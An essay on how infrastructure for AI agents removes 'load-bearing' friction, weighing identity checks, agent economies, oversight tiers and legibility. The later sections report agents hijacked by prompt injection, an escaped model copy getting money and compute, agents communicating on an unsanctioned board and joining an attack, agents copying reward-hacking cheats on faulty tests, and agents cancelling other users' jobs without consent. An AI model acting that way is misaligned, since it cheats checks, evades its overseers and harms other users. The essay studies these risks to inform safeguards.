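Friction is the time, effort or checks that slow an action. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues that some of it is "load bearing", meaning that a system works only because using it is a nuisance. Mowshowitz is writing about AI in general and doesn't oppose agent infrastructure. But the essay supplies the main idea for an argument against it:

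1. Friction in human systems limits how fast agents act, how many of them can act, and what resources they can get.
2. Infrastructure for agents removes that friction.
3. Nothing equally effective replaces it.

Mowshowitz's examples make it plausible that friction limits behaviour. A shop can offer generous returns because asking for a refund is annoying enough that most requests are honest. Courts can cope with the number of lawsuits because filing one is slow and expensive. Mowshowitz reports that in software, where AI has made applying for jobs easy, applications sent through public portals now get nowhere because employers receive so many.

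However, much of the friction agents face is already disappearing without special infrastructure. Agents complete most standard desktop tasks through the ordinary screen, and they can solve many CAPTCHAs. Refusing to build an agent interface for a shop therefore mainly makes the agent's visit slower and more expensive. Chan and colleagues argue instead that encouraging agents to use separate channels may be urgent, because agents that can use human interfaces well will have less reason to switch.

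The friction also wasn't designed as a safeguard against AI, so it protects people unevenly and nobody maintains it for that purpose. A shop that shortens its five-page returns form may unknowingly remove a useful limit on agents. Banks, by contrast, deliberately maintain identity checks like the one that models failed in *RepliBench*, and an agent can't get a legal name by becoming better at using websites.

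There is more support for the claim that agent infrastructure removes friction. PYMNTS's *Why Checkout Could Become AI Agents New Front Door* tells merchants that friction is becoming "a strategic liability", since every unnecessary click or login could lose them an agent's business. Chan and colleagues suggest higher request limits and shorter delays to attract agents to dedicated channels. They also list Gmail's phone number requirement at sign-up as an obstacle that might lead people to build separate communication systems for agents. But this requirement also hinders agents that have no principal.

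Infrastructure for agents can keep some checks in place. The payments protocol AP2 sends a bank's security challenge to the user. But companies have a commercial reason to interrupt users less, so the checks most likely to remain are those that the law requires or that protect the company's own money.

Mowshowitz proposes deliberately adding new frictions to replace those that are lost, preferably ones that transfer value instead of destroying it. A fee does this because someone receives the money, whereas nobody benefits from an hour a customer spends on hold. If a shop charged $2 for each return, an ordinary customer would hardly notice, but someone whose agents made 10,000 bogus returns would pay $20,000. However, a fee would do little to stop a rich attacker, and even a small one matters more to poorer customers.

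Mowshowitz also considers friction bad by default, because it wastes legitimate users' time and stops people from doing useful things. People often choose whichever option is less annoying, so extra checks that apply only to declared agents would give developers another reason to hide theirs.

These objections refute the general defence of slow forms and awkward menus, but they are much weaker against the narrower argument for keeping identity checks on access to money and computing power.

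### Interfaces that people can read

Another reason some researchers defend human interfaces is that people can see what happens on them. In *Terminal Is All You Need*, De Masi (2026) argues that an interface for agents has to let the agent operate it and let a person follow and direct the work. A bare API suits the agent but hides the work from the person. De Masi argues that a text terminal suits both because one stream of readable text serves as the conversation, the log and the place where the user approves actions.

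The argument rests on design theory and the popularity of terminal-based coding tools. De Masi reports no controlled test and acknowledges the need for one. One of the paper's main examples is Claude Code, where most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screens. Readable text makes supervision possible, but people still have to read and understand it.

*Affora*, a design system from September 2026, is meant to make graphical software easier for agents to use without making it harder for people to inspect or control. It recommends explicit controls, visible progress and results that users can recover from. Agents needed fewer actions and tokens with it in all four tested combinations of model and interface. This suggests that agents can share an interface with people without losing much efficiency, but the tests measured how agents performed, not how well people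 supervised them.

Readability may be hardest to keep when agents deal mainly with one another. Agents that often work together may develop abbreviations and conventions that save time but mean little to people, a danger that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "legibility collapse". A company could then have a complete log of its agents' messages and still be unable to explain a decision to a regulator.

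*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability (whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions) from legibility (whether people can understand them). It recommends that developers combine plans, tool calls and signs of compliance into a coherent account, and that agents follow shared conventions for explaining themselves to users and other agents. Legibility can therefore be part of agent infrastructure, but someone has to pay for it, and agents can trade without it.

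### How open should an agent economy be?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto take a middle position in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect agents to form their own economic layer, trading with each other faster than people can follow. They ask how freely this layer should trade with the human economy, and classify agent economies in two ways. An economy is intentional if people design it and emergent if it grows out of widespread use. It is permeable if events inside it easily affect the human economy, and impermeable if they don't.

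| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents shop and trade in today's markets | Agents trade mostly among themselves because dealing with people is impractical |
| Intentional | A designed agent market with controlled links to ordinary money | A sealed market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for the emergent, permeable kind, which in practice means agents taking part in the existing economy, as in the shoe errand. Their main cautionary example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have caused a sudden, severe fall in the US stock market. Agents that negotiate everyday purchases that fast could cause similar failures in other markets. They could also widen inequality, since early studies suggest that more capable agents get better deals for their users.

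An agent economy completely sealed off from the human economy would be useless because people could get no goods from it, so Tomašev and colleagues focus on the points where the two meet. One possibility is a separate currency for agents. A user might exchange $120 for agent credits, which the agent could then use to bid against other agents at any speed. Regulators could limit how quickly credits are converted back into dollars, and people could oversee large exchanges, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread to the human economy.

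Another control is proof of personhood, which shows that a unique human is behind an account without necessarily revealing who that person is. It would stop one operator from using thousands of fake accounts to collect a benefit meant for individuals. Regulators might also revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

Since people can't watch such a market in real time, Tomašev and colleagues propose oversight in three tiers:

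1. AI monitors enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or instability.
2. Automated systems place temporary holds on suspicious accounts or payments and collect the relevant records.
3. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complicated or especially important.

This approach accepts much of the argument for infrastructure but deliberately keeps some friction at the border. It has two serious weaknesses. First, permeability depends on everyone's combined choices, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise, so a shop that admits only registered agents may lose sales to one that admits all agents. Second, the border controls only agents that cross it openly, and an agent that shops through its user's ordinary account never has to exchange credits.

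The proposal is also untested. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, for example with a campus energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. Such a trial could show whether automated holds stop a failure from spreading, but it would be less informative about agents that try to avoid the system.

### An honest agent with a principal

The shoe buyer's agent benefits most from infrastructure. The user wants the shop to know whose agent it is, and a mandate can limit its spending to $120. If the agent orders the wrong size, the shop can trace the order and reverse it. The user loses some control if the agent no longer has to stop before payment, but the spending limit and a right to return the shoes make up for much of that.

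Honest agents can still cause trouble through their numbers. Suppose a million agents return every pair of shoes that their users find slightly disappointing. Each request is truthful, authorised and traceable, but the shop may be unable to keep its returns policy, which relied on most people not bothering. Attribution alone doesn't solve this, because nobody has done anything wrong. The shop could replace the effort that used to discourage returns with a limit of three free returns per customer a year, but it would then need agent infrastructure to show when several agents belong to the same customer.

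A separate currency would be excessive for an agent buying one pair of shoes. Tomašev and colleagues' approach becomes more useful if shopping agents start bidding against each other for scarce goods, because a fault in a popular model could then raise prices for people too.

### An agent that someone has manipulated

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent buy a $100 gift card and send the code to a thief. The agent's credentials are valid and the purchase is within the spending limit. Every record leads to the user, so attribution identifies the wrong person, at least at first. Canceling the agent's access helps only after someone notices the theft. A mandate that listed acceptable products, rather than only a maximum price, would have prevented this purchase.

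Chan and colleagues see some advantage in agent channels for defending against prompt injection. A web page can hide an injection in changes that people don't notice. An interface made for agents has fewer places to hide one, though ordinary text can still contain it. If an injection spreads from agent to agent like a computer worm, a shop can close its agent channel and keep serving people. But permanent agent IDs could help an attacker learn which services a valuable agent uses and plant an injection there.

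Human friction might save the user if the bank asks for confirmation and the user reads the message, but the evidence on approval prompts isn't encouraging. A delay would also give software time to act. Tomašev and colleagues, who call websites and other material designed to subvert agents "agent traps", would have an automated monitor freeze the payment before asking a person about it. That seems the best response to a theft at three in the morning, though it will also delay some honest purchases, and a monitor that reads the same page as the agent could be fooled by the same trap.

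### An agent with no principal

A system that merely offers credentials to cooperative agents wouldn't affect an escaped copy of a model, which could keep using the same websites as people. The copy becomes easier to control only if it can't get money or rent computers without a credential.

The friction argument is strongest here. x402 lets agents pay without an account, which is convenient for an ordinary agent but also lets an escaped one pay without finding a person to help. Some proposed identity systems wouldn't prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents Decentralized Identifiers, which an agent or its owner can control without a central authority. One type, intended for disposable agents, requires no registration. It can show that the same key signed two messages, but not that any person is answerable for them.

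Proof of personhood or a credential tied to a legal entity would fill that gap if banks and computing providers required it. The agent might pay a person to lend it an identity, but investigators would then have a person to look for. Infrastructure strengthens control over this agent if it preserves the identity check where the agent gets resources, and weakens control if it lets the agent avoid that check.

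### Agents that influence one another

A credential or spending limit usually applies to one agent, but agents can also act as a group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents may therefore find a way to communicate even if they aren't given an official one.

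Bad behaviour can spread through permitted channels too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. In many experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

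Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

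This complicates the case for attribution and logging, because agents can learn a trick from the records people use to supervise other agents, even when the record says that the trick failed. An operator may need to keep rejected work where investigators can read it but other agents can't. Similarly, Chan and colleagues propose that administrators could remove worms from agents' message channels. Starting a new agent may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, but the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes, and 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

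Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Warnings had much less effect once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, with 82% of agents still cheating.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a real company.

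A shared warning can also do harm if every agent reacts to it in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how agents and people chose between roads. People's habits varied, which may have helped to spread them across the roads, while the agents' similar reactions slowed their journeys. In one mixed setting, the average journey took people 44 minutes and agents 80. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, also warns that agents tend to act more alike than people do because the agents have similar training. An agent that behaves sensibly when tested alone may therefore contribute to a bad result when thousands of others make the same choice.

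Agents can also interfere with each other when they serve different users. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios with four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

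Communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Larger teams also had trouble with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, so a manager who looked only at the total might approve, though the affected users probably wouldn't. An agent ID would show those users which agent was responsible, but a server rule about who may cancel a job would protect them better.

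A single coordinator avoids many of these conflicts, but it sees every user's request and decides whose matters most, so everyone has to trust whoever runs it. Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve teams while keeping the agents separate. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. With the computing budget, adding a team leader that had no jobs of its own helped. A small, deliberate piece of friction that works at the agents' own speed was also effective. The platform made each agent read the others' messages before committing to an action.
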